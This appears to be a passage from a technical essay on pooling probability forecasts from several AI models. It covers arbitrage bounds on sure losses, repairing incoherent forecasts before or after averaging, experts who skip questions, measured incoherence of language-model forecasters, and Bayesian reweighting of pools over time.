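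2. **Move from the linear pool to T.** One way to reach a coherent list from T is to go to L first and then to the coherent list nearest to L. This route has a length of |T − L| + d(L), and the shortest route can't be longer. Therefore d(T) ≤ d(L) + |T − L|, and combining this with step 1 gives the result.

The betting version of step 1 shows when averaging helps. A set of tickets pays the same amount whatever the opponent paid for it, so its guaranteed gain against a linear pool is the weighted average of its guaranteed gains against the members, some of which may be negative. An opponent betting against the members separately can choose the best bets for each, but one betting against the pool has to use the same set against all of them.

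All the distances must use the same measure. Suppose the members are coherent, and a pool overprices each of ten mutually exclusive outcomes by 0.01. An opponent who may stake 1 on every ticket gains 0.10. Comparing that gain with the largest change in any single price, 0.01, would seem to refute the inequality.

### When the members are coherent

When the members are coherent, the first terms of the bound are zero. The pool's arbitrage profit, and so its sure loss, is then at most the departure, which is the pool's distance from the nearest linear pool. An operator who has computed the departure for a list of questions therefore has a limit on both kinds of loss. In the election example, the candidate-by-candidate log-odds prices of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 reach this limit, since the sure loss and the departure are both 0.1. A price of one third for each candidate has a departure of 0.467 but no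 sure loss.

This case matters for systems that send each question to a different model. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes four specialist models that each forecast whether one sector would produce the largest IPO by a US AI startup in 2026. No model was told that the four sectors covered every possibility, and the four probabilities totaled 2.50. An opponent could sell the operator one ticket on each sector at these prices and gain 1.50. The inequality then implies that the differences between these prices and any linear pool of coherent forecasts the models would have given for the full list sum to at least 1.50, whatever those forecasts were.

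Kotawala proves that routing questions among coherent models in this way is guaranteed to be safe only if no logical link connects questions sent to different models. Averaging avoids the problem but requires every model to answer every question, so four models need four times as many queries.

### When the members are incoherent

Suppose model A gives X and not-X prices of 0.7 and 0.4, and model B gives them 0.5 and 0.3.

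| | X | not-X | Total | Profit, stakes total 1 | Profit, each stake up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The inequality limits an opponent's arbitrage profit against the average to 0.075 when the stakes total 1, but the actual profit is only 0.025. A's prices are too high and B's are too low, so the opponent would sell tickets to A and buy them from B. Buying half a ticket of each kind guarantees a gain of 0.10 against B and a loss of 0.05 against A, and therefore a gain of 0.025 against the average.

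A pooled forecast is never more incoherent than its members are on average, but it can be just as incoherent. If every model's prices for a list of candidates total 1.3, the prices in any weighted average also total 1.3. Adding more models doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Yuan and colleagues' tests of a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 are consistent with this. Averaging ten runs reduced the squared error in the totals by 76% for an event and its opposite, but by only 21% for questions with three or more mutually exclusive answers. Random variation between runs would mostly cancel, so the remaining error probably comes from a bias that the runs share.

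The average can also be more exploitable than its most coherent member. If A had been coherent, an equal-weight pool with B would still have allowed an arbitrage profit of 0.05. More weight on coherent members lowers the bound. In the original example, a weight of two thirds on A makes the total 1 because the opposite errors of A and B cancel, regardless of how accurate A is.

An operator who keeps equal weights must move the average to remove the remaining sure loss. When stakes total 1, the average's arbitrage profit equals its distance to the nearest coherent prices, measured by the largest change in any one price. Here the nearest prices are 0.625 and 0.375, each 0.025 away. Dividing both prices by their total of 0.95 also gives coherent prices, about 0.632 and 0.368, with the same summed change of 0.05. But the larger of the two changes is 0.032, so this isn't the smallest move.

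Removing a sure loss can appear to create an expected loss by every model's prices. Suppose B's prices are 0.6 and 0.5 instead. Both models' prices now total 1.1, so every linear pool is incoherent and no coherent assessment can match one. The smallest repair changes the average prices from 0.65 and 0.45 to 0.6 and 0.4. An operator who sells half a ticket on X and half a ticket on not-X at the repaired prices collects 0.5. Each model's prices value the pair at 0.55, which implies a loss of 0.05, but the pair is certain to pay exactly 0.5, so the operator loses nothing. To avoid such false alarms, an operator can repair each model's forecast first and then measure the pool's departure from the linear pools of the repaired forecasts.

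### Repairing before or after pooling

The operator may get a different result by repairing the forecasts before pooling them than by pooling them first and repairing the average. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, studies this using an example of two influenza experts. Amira gives a probability of 0.5 that the next pandemic will occur in 2019 and 0.1 that it will not, while Benito gives 0.2 and 0.6.

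Pettigrew compares two kinds of repair, each of which picks the coherent forecast nearest to the original. Least-squares repair minimizes the sum of the squared changes. For m mutually exclusive events that cover all cases, it adds (1 − total)/m to every probability. Kullback–Leibler repair minimizes a measure from information theory that depends on the ratios between the probabilities, and it divides every probability by the total.

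| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Amira, original | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Amira, least-squares repair | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Amira, Kullback–Leibler repair | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Benito, original | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Benito, least-squares repair | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Benito, Kullback–Leibler repair | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Amira's probability for "yes" can thus become 0.7 or 0.83 before anyone has considered Benito's opinion. Pettigrew calls the logarithmic pool "geometric pooling". With a weight of 0.4 on Amira and 0.6 on Benito, the pooled probabilities of "yes" are as follows.

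| Pooling | Repair | Repair first | Pool first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Least squares | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| Linear | Kullback–Leibler | 0.483 | 0.444 |
| Geometric | Kullback–Leibler | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| Geometric | Least squares | 0.458 | 0.496 |

With linear pooling and least-squares repair, it makes no difference whether the forecasts are repaired before or after pooling, because the amount added to the average is the average of the amounts added to the members' forecasts. The same is true of geometric pooling with Kullback–Leibler repair. Repairing one member's forecast divides all its probabilities by the same number, which changes every geometric mean by the same factor, and the final rescaling removes that factor.

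If the operator averages first and then divides by the pooled total, a member whose probabilities have a larger total gains influence. Amira's total is 0.6 and Benito's is 0.8, so Amira's effective weight falls from 0.4 to one third, although nothing about Benito's expertise justifies the change.

Pettigrew proves that these are the only matching pairs within a large family of distance measures, the additive Bregman divergences. The theorem assumes that distance is measured from the coherent forecast to the original. Kullback–Leibler distance depends on the direction, and the methods match less neatly in reverse. Choosing the coherent forecast that minimizes the members' average distance in the reverse direction gives 0.444, the same as averaging and then dividing by the total, but repairing the forecasts before pooling them still gives a different result.

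A funder who acts on any probability above 0.45 would act on 0.483 but not on 0.444. Pettigrew argues that such a funder can't justify either decision without a principled reason to prefer one order, and that this is a reason to use a matching pair. One possible reason to repair first is that an aggregate is only as good as its inputs, but Pettigrew answers that a later repair may leave the aggregate just as good. One possible reason to repair last is that if a forecaster considered each proposition separately, the operator should keep the answers separate for as long as possible. Most language-model forecasts are made this way, but Pettigrew finds the argument weak because considering the propositions separately is what caused the incoherence.

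Pettigrew's formula also leaves out a case where the order of linear pooling and least-squares repair matters, because subtracting the same amount from every probability can push a small one below zero. Suppose one model gives three candidates 0.9, 0.9 and 0, and another gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The nearest coherent forecast to the first model's is (0.5, 0.5, 0), since the third probability can't fall any further. Repairing first and then averaging gives the third candidate 0.30, but averaging first and then repairing gives about 0.167. The order doesn't matter for a single yes-or-no question, because the equal shift always leaves both probabilities between 0 and 1.

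### Other kinds of logical link

Adding a redundant question can make methods that agreed before give different results. In Pettigrew's second example, Carmen and Donal give probabilities that the next pandemic will come in 2019, in 2020, in neither year, and in "2019 or 2020". Carmen's probabilities, in that order, are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, and Donal's are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9. Both sets are coherent, so neither needs repair.

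With equal weights, linear pooling gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for the three exclusive events and 0.7 for "2019 or 2020". The result is the same whether one averages all four answers, averages the first three and adds the first two to get the fourth, or finds the coherent forecast with the smallest average squared distance from the two experts' forecasts. Geometric pooling of the three exclusive events gives about 0.398, 0.345 and 0.257, so "2019 or 2020" gets 0.743. Minimizing the average Kullback–Leibler distance over all four events instead gives 0.390, 0.338, 0.272 and 0.728. Pettigrew sees this discrepancy as a reason to prefer linear pooling and least squares.

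When forecasters, unlike Carmen and Donal, are incoherent and one event implies another but not the reverse, the order of repairing and averaging can matter even for least squares. Yuan and colleagues' forecaster gave 0.40 to a win by at least 1% and 0.50 to a win by at least 5%. Suppose a second, coherent forecaster gives 0.60 and 0.30. The nearest coherent forecast to the first is 0.45 for both events, so repairing first and then averaging gives 0.525 and 0.375. Averaging the original answers gives 0.50 and 0.40, which needs no repair.

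Pooling first has one advantage that holds for any list of events. For a coherent forecast R and any linear pool L of the members,

w₁|R − P₁|² + … + wₙ|R − Pₙ|² = |R − L|² + w₁|L − P₁|² + … + wₙ|L − Pₙ|²,

where |·| is ordinary straight-line distance. Only the first term on the right depends on R. The coherent forecast nearest to the linear pool is therefore also the one with the smallest average squared distance from the members. An operator who wants to change the members' answers as little as possible, by this measure, should average first and repair afterwards.

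The operator can repair a large list in pieces. Kotawala uses a method that cycles through groups of constraints, adjusting the prices to satisfy one group at a time. A correction at each step makes the result approach the nearest coherent list. The operator still has to write down the logical links, and Kotawala leaves open how to recover them from a system's free-form text.

### Forecasters who skip questions

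Linear averaging also requires every member to answer every question. Predd, Osherson, Kulkarni and Poor (2008), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, observe that human experts may skip questions and may be incoherent. Their method accepts incoherent forecasts and lets experts choose which events to assess, while keeping much of the simplicity of averaging.

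Missing answers can create a sure loss even when all the members are coherent. In the election example, suppose model 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while model 2 gives a probability only for B, 0.8. Averaging the available answers gives 0.8, 0.45 and 0.1, a total of 1.35. An opponent can sell the operator all three tickets and gain 0.35. The weights vary by question, since model 1 has all the weight on A and C but only half on B.

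The usual remedy is the coherent approximation principle, which Osherson and Vardi introduced in 2006. It picks the coherent forecast with the smallest total squared difference from the panel's answers, ignoring any that are missing. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) bases it on a principle of minimal mutilation, which is to change flawed opinions no more than necessary. *Scalable Algorithms* adds a statistical reason. If the true probabilities are coherent and each answer adds independent random noise of the same size, this forecast makes the panel's answers most likely. The assumption of independent noise is doubtful for language models, whose errors may share a bias.

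In the election example, the principle gives A about 0.633, B about 0.367 and C zero. This is coherent but unattractive. C loses its whole probability because a shift that barely changes a favorite's probability can reduce an outsider's to zero. The method also treats model 2 as giving no information about A, although its probability of 0.8 for B leaves at most 0.2 for A. If model 2 had also given 0.1 to A and 0.1 to C, the equal-weight pool would have given A 0.45. An operator who can ask a language model for its missing probabilities should do so before relying on the repair.

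Later work gives forecasters different weights. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* addresses large panels whose members answer different questions and differ in credibility. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* sets each forecaster's weight according to how coherent their answers are. By the inequality above, shifting weight to more coherent members lowers the limit on the arbitrage profit that can be made against the pool. The effect on the pool's accuracy depends on whether coherent forecasters also tend to be accurate.

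### What repair does to accuracy

Moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest coherent one improves its accuracy in every possible outcome, when accuracy is measured over the whole list of probabilities. Pettigrew takes this theorem from earlier work by Predd and others. In the example with models A and B, the averaged probabilities are 0.6 for X and 0.35 for not-X. Their total squared error is 0.2825 if X happens and 0.7825 if it doesn't. Repairing the forecast to 0.625 and 0.375 reduces these errors to 0.28125 and 0.78125. The reduction is 0.00125 either way, which is the squared distance between the two forecasts.

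The guarantee doesn't cover each question separately, so an operator who cares about only one of them can end up worse off. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the true chances of a win by 1% and by 5% are 0.40 and 0.30, and the original forecasts are 0.40 and 0.50. Changing both forecasts to 0.45 makes the first one wrong, but the total squared distance from the true chances still falls, from 0.040 to 0.025, because the second forecast improves by more than the first worsens.

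Repairing incoherent forecasts also requires the logical links between them to be right. Kotawala repaired routed forecasts and measured their accuracy with the Brier score, which uses squared errors, so lower is better. The repair reduced the score by 0.0137 for pairs of an event and its opposite, by 0.0076 for questions linked by "and", and by 0.0048 for exclusive answers that cover all cases. For questions linked by "or", the score rose by 0.0027, which could be due to chance. Kotawala attributes the rise to a few recorded results that broke the assumed logic. When that happens, a repair can push a forecast away from the truth.

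Kotawala sorted the forecasts by their distance from coherence. Repairing the incoherence did not measurably improve the Brier score for the half closest to coherence, but improved it by 0.012 for the next quarter and by 0.054 for the most incoherent quarter. The benefit also depends on how someone uses the forecast. A bettor who divided money in proportion to the quoted probabilities gained noticeably from the repair, but one whose betting rule already corrected the incoherence gained almost nothing.

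Yuan and colleagues tested repair on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its opposite or a version with a higher threshold, and asked the GPT-5.1 forecaster all of them. They compared several ways to revise the answers and scored each by its accuracy on the original questions.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of totals | Change in violations of ordering |
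|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares repair | −2.79% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.57% | −42% | −53% |
| GPT-5.1 asked to reconcile the answers | +3.98% | −100% | −100% |
| Trained model that also reads the forecaster's reasoning | −9.32% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model without the reasoning | −2.67% | −82% | −79% |

Least-squares repair removed every violation but improved accuracy by less than a third as much as the trained model did. The repair has no information about which of two conflicting answers has better evidence, so it changes both. The trained model lost most of its advantage without access to the forecaster's reasoning, which suggests that the evidence behind the answers matters more than the arithmetic used to reconcile them. Averaging ten runs was nearly as accurate as the trained model, and the difference was not statistically significant.

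Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile the answers made them coherent but less accurate. When Kotawala had a language model combine the specialists' forecasts, the average distance from coherence fell from 0.214 to 0.028, but 7 of 100 lists became less coherent. Least-squares repair reduced that distance to zero on every list, in about a millisecond each.

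## How incoherent AI forecasts are in tests

A pool's exposure to a sure loss depends partly on how incoherent its members are. Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence by asking 15 language models to forecast how a stock would move on the next trading day. They used two stocks for each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025, giving 100 stock-days. Each prompt showed the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but not the company's name.

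Cut-off points at −1, 0 and 1 divide the possible returns into four ranges. Combining these ranges gives 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. Andrews and Sarkar asked about each event in a separate session, as happens when many users put different questions to the same system. They computed the arbitrage profit on each list of 14 answers, with stakes that total 1. Of the 365,100 answers they collected, 345,500 came from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which they used for every experiment beyond the basic comparison.

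### Fifteen models on the same questions

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model, with a mean arbitrage profit of 0.0021, and Mistral Small 3.2 was the least, with a mean of 0.1994. Since the profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent list, GPT-OSS-120B's answers would have to move by about 0.2 percentage points on average to become coherent, and Mistral's by about 20. For comparison, a model that gave an event and its opposite 0.7 each would allow a profit of 0.2.

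Even the smaller figure is too large to come from rounding. The models answered to four decimal places, so rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions were unevenly spread. At least half of the total profit came from the 15 of 100 stock-days on which the profit was 0.005 or more.

The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.1966 to 0.2157. A forecaster who knows nothing about stocks and gives each range a probability of one quarter is perfectly coherent, and scores 0.2143 on these 14 events whatever the stock does. The least accurate model did slightly worse than this forecaster, and the most accurate did only 8% better. One-day returns are so hard to predict that the scores had little room to differ. Of the 105 pairs of models, Andrews and Sarkar could tell 101 apart by arbitrage profits but only 32 by Brier scores. Some models'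 training data also ran past the sample period, which may have improved their Brier scores.

Measuring coherence doesn't require knowing outcomes, so the same method works for distant events. When the questions were about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, GPT-OSS-120B's mean profit was between 0.0070 and 0.0080.

### Links between questions

In another experiment, Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B the returns of two stocks and asked about the 14 events for each stock and 16 joint events, such as both stocks falling by more than one standard deviation. Without the joint events, the two stocks' lists of forecasts have no logical connection, so an opponent can do no better than to put the whole stake on the more incoherent list. Adding the joint events raised the mean profit by 0.0024, more than the entire profit in the basic test.

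A longer list also gives the opponent more bets to choose from, so Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight events, each with four single-stock events and four joint events. In the "linked" sets, the four joint events together made up one of the single-stock events, so their probabilities had to sum to its probability. In the "dispersed" sets, the joint events belonged to different single-stock events, so this constraint did not apply. The mean profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets. A similar comparison using one stock on two days gave a difference of 0.0021.

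An operator therefore can't assume that a model nearly coherent on a simple list will stay so on one with many logical links.

### How the question is asked

Andrews and Sarkar then returned to the 14 one-day events and changed one part of the procedure at a time.

| Change | Effect on GPT-OSS-120B's mean arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Add how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count the past returns in each range, then use judgment | Much higher |
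| Name the company | Somewhat higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Add an irrelevant remark | Higher for most remarks, by up to about ten times |

The first two changes are based on the same statistics but had opposite effects, possibly because the added frequencies give every session the same starting point, while a model that counts for itself may reach different totals in different sessions.

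The irrelevant remarks came from the user requesting the forecast. The two with the largest effects were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a remark that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%. Mentioning a phone battery at 70% or a morning coffee also made the forecasts significantly less coherent. An optimistic user might know something about the stock, which would justify changing the probabilities but not making them incoherent.

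Dragonevskiy gives a theoretical reason why a question's wording can affect a model's forecast. Suppose a model is trained on equal amounts of text from two writers, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. There are two styles, and each writer uses a different one for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of their text. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of (1 + ρ)/2 in the asserter's usual style and (1 − ρ)/2 in the denier's, because style is evidence of who is writing. An opponent can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true at the lower price, sell an identical one at the higher price, and make a profit of ρ whether or not the claim is true. More text of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model already predicts it perfectly. In Dragonevskiy's tests of models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, answers in a single format were close to coherent,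 but bets across formats and negations guaranteed profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked.

Measured incoherence also depends on how the probabilities are extracted from the model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares two methods on one model, Qwen3.8-27B. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should sum to 1. Probabilities taken from the model's first output token violated this rule by 0.293, while probabilities that the model wrote out violated it by 0.122.

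*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends testing a model within one fixed role, because it is not clear that its answers in different roles should agree. Within a role, different answers to two wordings of the same question count as incoherence.

Asking all 14 questions together reduced the profit to about the level that rounding alone could cause. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar effect when they tested three models on 30 groups of linked questions about politics, technology and other world events. In separate chats, nearly every model broke each of the three rules tested in more than half of the groups. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate fell to 10%, and Gemma-4-31B failed on only one group. The sample is small, but both results suggest that these models can apply the rules of probability when they see related questions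 together. An operator who knows all the questions in advance can therefore remove much of the incoherence before pooling by asking each model all of them at once.

### Tests beyond the stock market

GPT-OSS-120B's figures for stock returns are small compared with those for a forecaster of world events. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with web search on ForecastBench questions and added its probabilities for each event and its opposite. The squared gap between this total and 1 averaged 0.0468. That corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.22 and an arbitrage profit of about 0.11, roughly fifty times GPT-OSS-120B's mean on stocks, though the comparison is rough because squaring gives large gaps more influence. GPT-OSS-120B was given the same 60 returns in every session, whereas GPT-5.1 could find different evidence each time it searched.

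An earlier test covered more kinds of logical link. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, defined ten checks and applied them to questions from prediction markets and questions generated from news articles. They measured violations with a different kind of arbitrage, in which an opponent trades with an automated market maker. The opponent moves an event's price from p to p′, and earns log(p′/p) if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. If an event has a price of a and its opposite has a price of b, the opponent does best by moving the event's price to the log-odds average of a and 1 − b, and the opposite's price to match. The guaranteed profit is

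−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

By the logarithmic measure, the profit is about 0.010 for prices of 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.057 for prices of 0.89 and 0.01. Both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1, so both have a profit of 0.05 by Andrews and Sarkar's measure. The logarithmic measure gives the second pair a larger profit because it is sensitive to the ratio between a small probability and its corrected value. Results in the two units are therefore not directly comparable.

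Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed when the profit was at least 0.01, which is about the profit available when the probabilities for two evenly matched candidates add up to 1.1. The table gives the failure rates for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. It also gives the correlation between violation size and Brier score across the forecasters that did no worse than random guessing. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

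| Check | o1-mini failures, market questions | o1-mini failures, news questions | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite sum to 1 | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A and B" is compatible with A and with B | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "A and B" equals A times "B given A" | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
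| All ten checks combined | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Each check covers only a few questions at a time. Andrews prefers the linear program that computes the arbitrage profit because it covers every logical link in a list. By de Finetti's theorem, a list with zero arbitrage profit passes every other coherence test that uses the same answers.

Newer models still fail some kinds of check much more often than others. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five recent models from Google, Mistral and Anthropic gave "A and B" a higher probability than A in 0% to 10% of cases. On "dose-response" questions, which vary the size of some factor, their forecasts broke the expected order in 28% to 33% of cases.

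### What averaging does to incoherence

Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times. All five answers were identical in 95% of cases, so averaging could remove little random variation, and the mean profit fell only modestly. Averaging ten runs helped Yuan and colleagues' forecaster more, but mainly on pairs of questions about an event and its opposite.

Forecasts from different models should vary more than repeated forecasts from one model, but there appears to be no published measurement of the arbitrage profit that averaging across models allows. The closest is Kotawala's test of four models on 1,876 groups of linked questions, which let a different model answer each question in a group instead of averaging the models' forecasts. Even after Kotawala had repaired each model's own forecasts, between 33% and 94% of the combined lists of forecasts were incoherent. The profit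 from averaging could be calculated from Andrews and Sarkar's data, since all 15 models answered the same questions.

For now, the inequality from the previous section gives an upper limit, since a pooled forecast allows no more profit than its members do on average. With equal weights on GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral Small 3.2, the mean profit is therefore at most (0.0021 + 0.1994)/2, or about 0.101. The actual profit is lower if the models' errors partly cancel, as those of models A and B did earlier, but not if the errors point the same way.

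GPT-OSS-120B's errors are too small to cancel much of Mistral's. Some sets of bets pay the same amount in every outcome, such as one ticket on an event and one on its opposite. The reverse of such a set also pays a fixed amount, so an opponent who places the set against GPT-OSS-120B can't lose more than the arbitrage profit available against that model. If the best bets against Mistral are always of this kind, an opponent's mean profit against the equal-weight pool is at least (0.1994 − 0.0021)/2, or about 0.099, which is nearly fifty times the profit against GPT-OSS-120B alone. That condition is plausible here, because the 14 events include every combination of the four ranges, and most contradictions among them break an equation between probabilities. With only 5% of the weight on Mistral, the upper limit on the mean profit falls to about 0.012.

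When the models in a pool are similarly incoherent, the effect of averaging depends on whether they share a bias. *Beyond Calibration* describes a model, Jev, that agrees too readily with individual statements, so its probabilities for three exclusive answers total 0.14 too much. Averaging wouldn't remove this bias if every model in the pool had it. The similar failure rates in *OptimismBench* may point to a shared weakness, but they don't show whether the models failed on the same questions or erred in the same direction.

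### Coherence and accuracy

In Andrews and Sarkar's test, the more coherent models were also more accurate. The rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because incoherence itself worsens the Brier score. Repairing a list of forecasts lowers its total squared error by at least the square of its arbitrage profit. A mean profit of 0.1994 therefore adds at least 0.0028 to the average score over 14 events, about 15% of the gap between the best and worst models.

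The correlations in Paleka and colleagues' tests varied more. The check on conditional probabilities was closely related to accuracy, but the simplest check, on an event and its opposite, had a negative correlation on news questions. Better models may also be more coherent and more accurate without one causing the other. For the same forecasters, the error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 for market questions and 0.38 for news questions. These figures are not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks combined.

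Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more coherent. Their system asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and replaced its answers with the prices that an arbitrageur would move them to. The system became more coherent on the checks used to correct it, but its accuracy and its coherence on other checks did not reliably improve. There is some evidence that training for accuracy improves coherence. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions and found fewer arbitrage violations, although they had not trained it for coherence.

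A forecaster can also be coherent without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question passes several of their checks, including the one for opposites. When Dragonevskiy trained small models to avoid sure losses, half of the runs ended with such uninformative answers, until an extra training term rewarded calibration (a match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies). In a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, incoherence fell almost to zero, but the model was nearly certain of its answer to most questions.

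Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, show how near-certainty can hide incoherence. They used questions that take two steps, such as identifying a film's director and then naming the director's birthplace. A model should be at least as confident in its final answer when the prompt supplies the first one. When they measured confidence by sampling 16 answers and counting how many agreed, supplying the first answer lowered confidence on 31% of questions. When they asked the model to state its confidence, this happened on only 4.9%, because the model claimed to be almost certain nearly every time. The stated confidences were much less well calibrated, and their total across rival answers to the same question differed from 1 by an average of 5.06. An operator who gives more weight to models that pass a few coherence checks could therefore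 favor the most overconfident one.

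## Why a linear pool can still lose when forecasters learn

When forecasters learn, an operator who pools their new forecasts quotes new prices. If the pool's weights are fixed, an opponent who trades only at today's prices or only at tomorrow's can't guarantee a profit, but one who trades on both days still can.

### A sure loss over two days

Suppose two models forecast a bill that must pass a committee before it can become law. Let E be the event that the committee passes the bill, and A the event that it becomes law.

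| | P(E) | P(A given E) | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Model 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Equal-weight pool, today | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.37 |

The pool's 0.74 is its probability for A divided by its probability for E, 0.37/0.5. Tomorrow the committee votes. If it passes the bill, the models' probabilities for A become 0.9 and 0.1, and the equal-weight pool gives 0.5. The opponent profits from the gap between 0.74 and 0.5 with three trades:

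1. **Today**, the opponent sells the operator a conditional bet for 0.74. It pays 1 if the bill becomes law, and the opponent refunds the price if the committee rejects the bill. At the pooled prices this is fair, because it amounts to buying a ticket on A for 0.37 and selling 0.74 of a ticket on E for 0.37.
2. **Today**, the opponent also sells the operator 0.24 of a ticket on E for 0.12.
3. **Tomorrow**, if the committee passes the bill, the opponent buys a ticket on A from the operator for 0.5.

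| Opponent's gain | Bill becomes law | Passes committee, not law | Committee rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet, sold at 0.74 | −0.26 | +0.74 | 0 |
| 0.24 of a ticket on E, sold for 0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| Ticket on A, bought at 0.5 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Total | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.12 |

Today's two trades have a positive expected gain for the operator under model 1's forecast, and tomorrow's trade has one under model 2's. But no single model's forecasts give all three trades a positive expected gain.

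The test of a forecasting record described earlier wouldn't detect this problem. Weights of one half produce every price in the record, so the record's departure is zero. The test values each day's trades at that day's forecasts, so it doesn't account for changes in the models' probabilities for the same tickets from one day to another.

The opponent's gain is today's price for A minus the price of E times tomorrow's price for A, or 0.37 − 0.5 × 0.5. For two models, this simplifies to

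w₁w₂ × (difference in P(E)) × (difference in P(A given E)) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.12.

If the result is negative, the opponent reverses the trades. The result is zero only if one model has all the weight, the models agree on the probability of E, or they agree on the probability of A given E. These are the three exceptions in a 1964 theorem by Madansky, which Pettigrew discusses.

In an example from *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014), the board of Acme Corp is split evenly into two blocs. One bloc gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, and the other reverses these numbers. Both treat the two outcomes as independent, so both give a probability of 5/9 that exactly one factory succeeds. A stockbroker's first bet costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 in that case. The expected payout is about $20,560, so every member likes the bet and the board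 accepts.

A year later, the anvil factory has failed. The stockbroker now charges $18,000 for a bet that pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The average probability of that is 1/2, which makes the bet worth $18,500, so the board accepts again. It has paid $38,000 in total and will receive exactly $37,000. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the stockbroker would have offered the same bet on the balloon factory succeeding. The board loses $1,000 in every case, even if the stockbroker announces the whole plan in advance.

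The anvil factory's failure doesn't change any member's view of balloons. It should still change the pool, because it is evidence for the bloc that doubted anvils, and that bloc is optimistic about balloons. Updating the original pool raises the balloon factory's chance of success to 5/9. The second bet is then worth only about $16,400, so the board would decline it.

### Reweighting by the evidence

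Applying Bayes' rule to a linear pool gives another linear pool, but with new weights:

P(A given E) = Σ wᵢPᵢ(E)Pᵢ(A given E) / Σ wᵢPᵢ(E).

The operator multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member gave to E, then divides by the total so that the weights sum to 1. In the example, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the new weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The pooled probability of A is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which equals the pool's probability of A given E from the day before, so the opponent no longer profits.

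Pettigrew, who credits this result to Howard Raiffa, uses it to defend linear pooling. Four claims usually can't all be true: individuals should update by Bayes' rule, groups should too, group probabilities should be linear pools, and the weights should stay the same when evidence arrives. Pettigrew thinks accuracy supports the first three, so he rejects the fourth. If weights reflect reliability, a member who gave a higher probability to what happened should get more weight. Hannes Leitgeb keeps the weights fixed and replaces Bayes' rule with a different way of updating, called imaging.

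Julia Staffel objects that the changes in weight can be too large. Suppose two polling experts, Ann and Nate, have been equally accurate throughout their careers. Ann then gives an event a probability of 0.8, Nate gives it 0.2, and it happens. This one forecast raises Ann's weight from 0.5 to 0.8. Pettigrew agrees that this is counterintuitive but replies that one later success for Nate could reverse it. He also compares the case to a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. After 500 heads and 500 tails, the two biases are equally likely, but one more head makes the 80% bias four times as likely as the 20% bias.

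The comparison is weaker for forecasters because both models may be wrong, whereas one of the two biases must be correct. Repeated reweighting also tends to give one model almost all the weight, even when its advantage is modest. If model 1 assigns each day's outcome a probability 10% higher than model 2 does, its weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.99 after 50 days.

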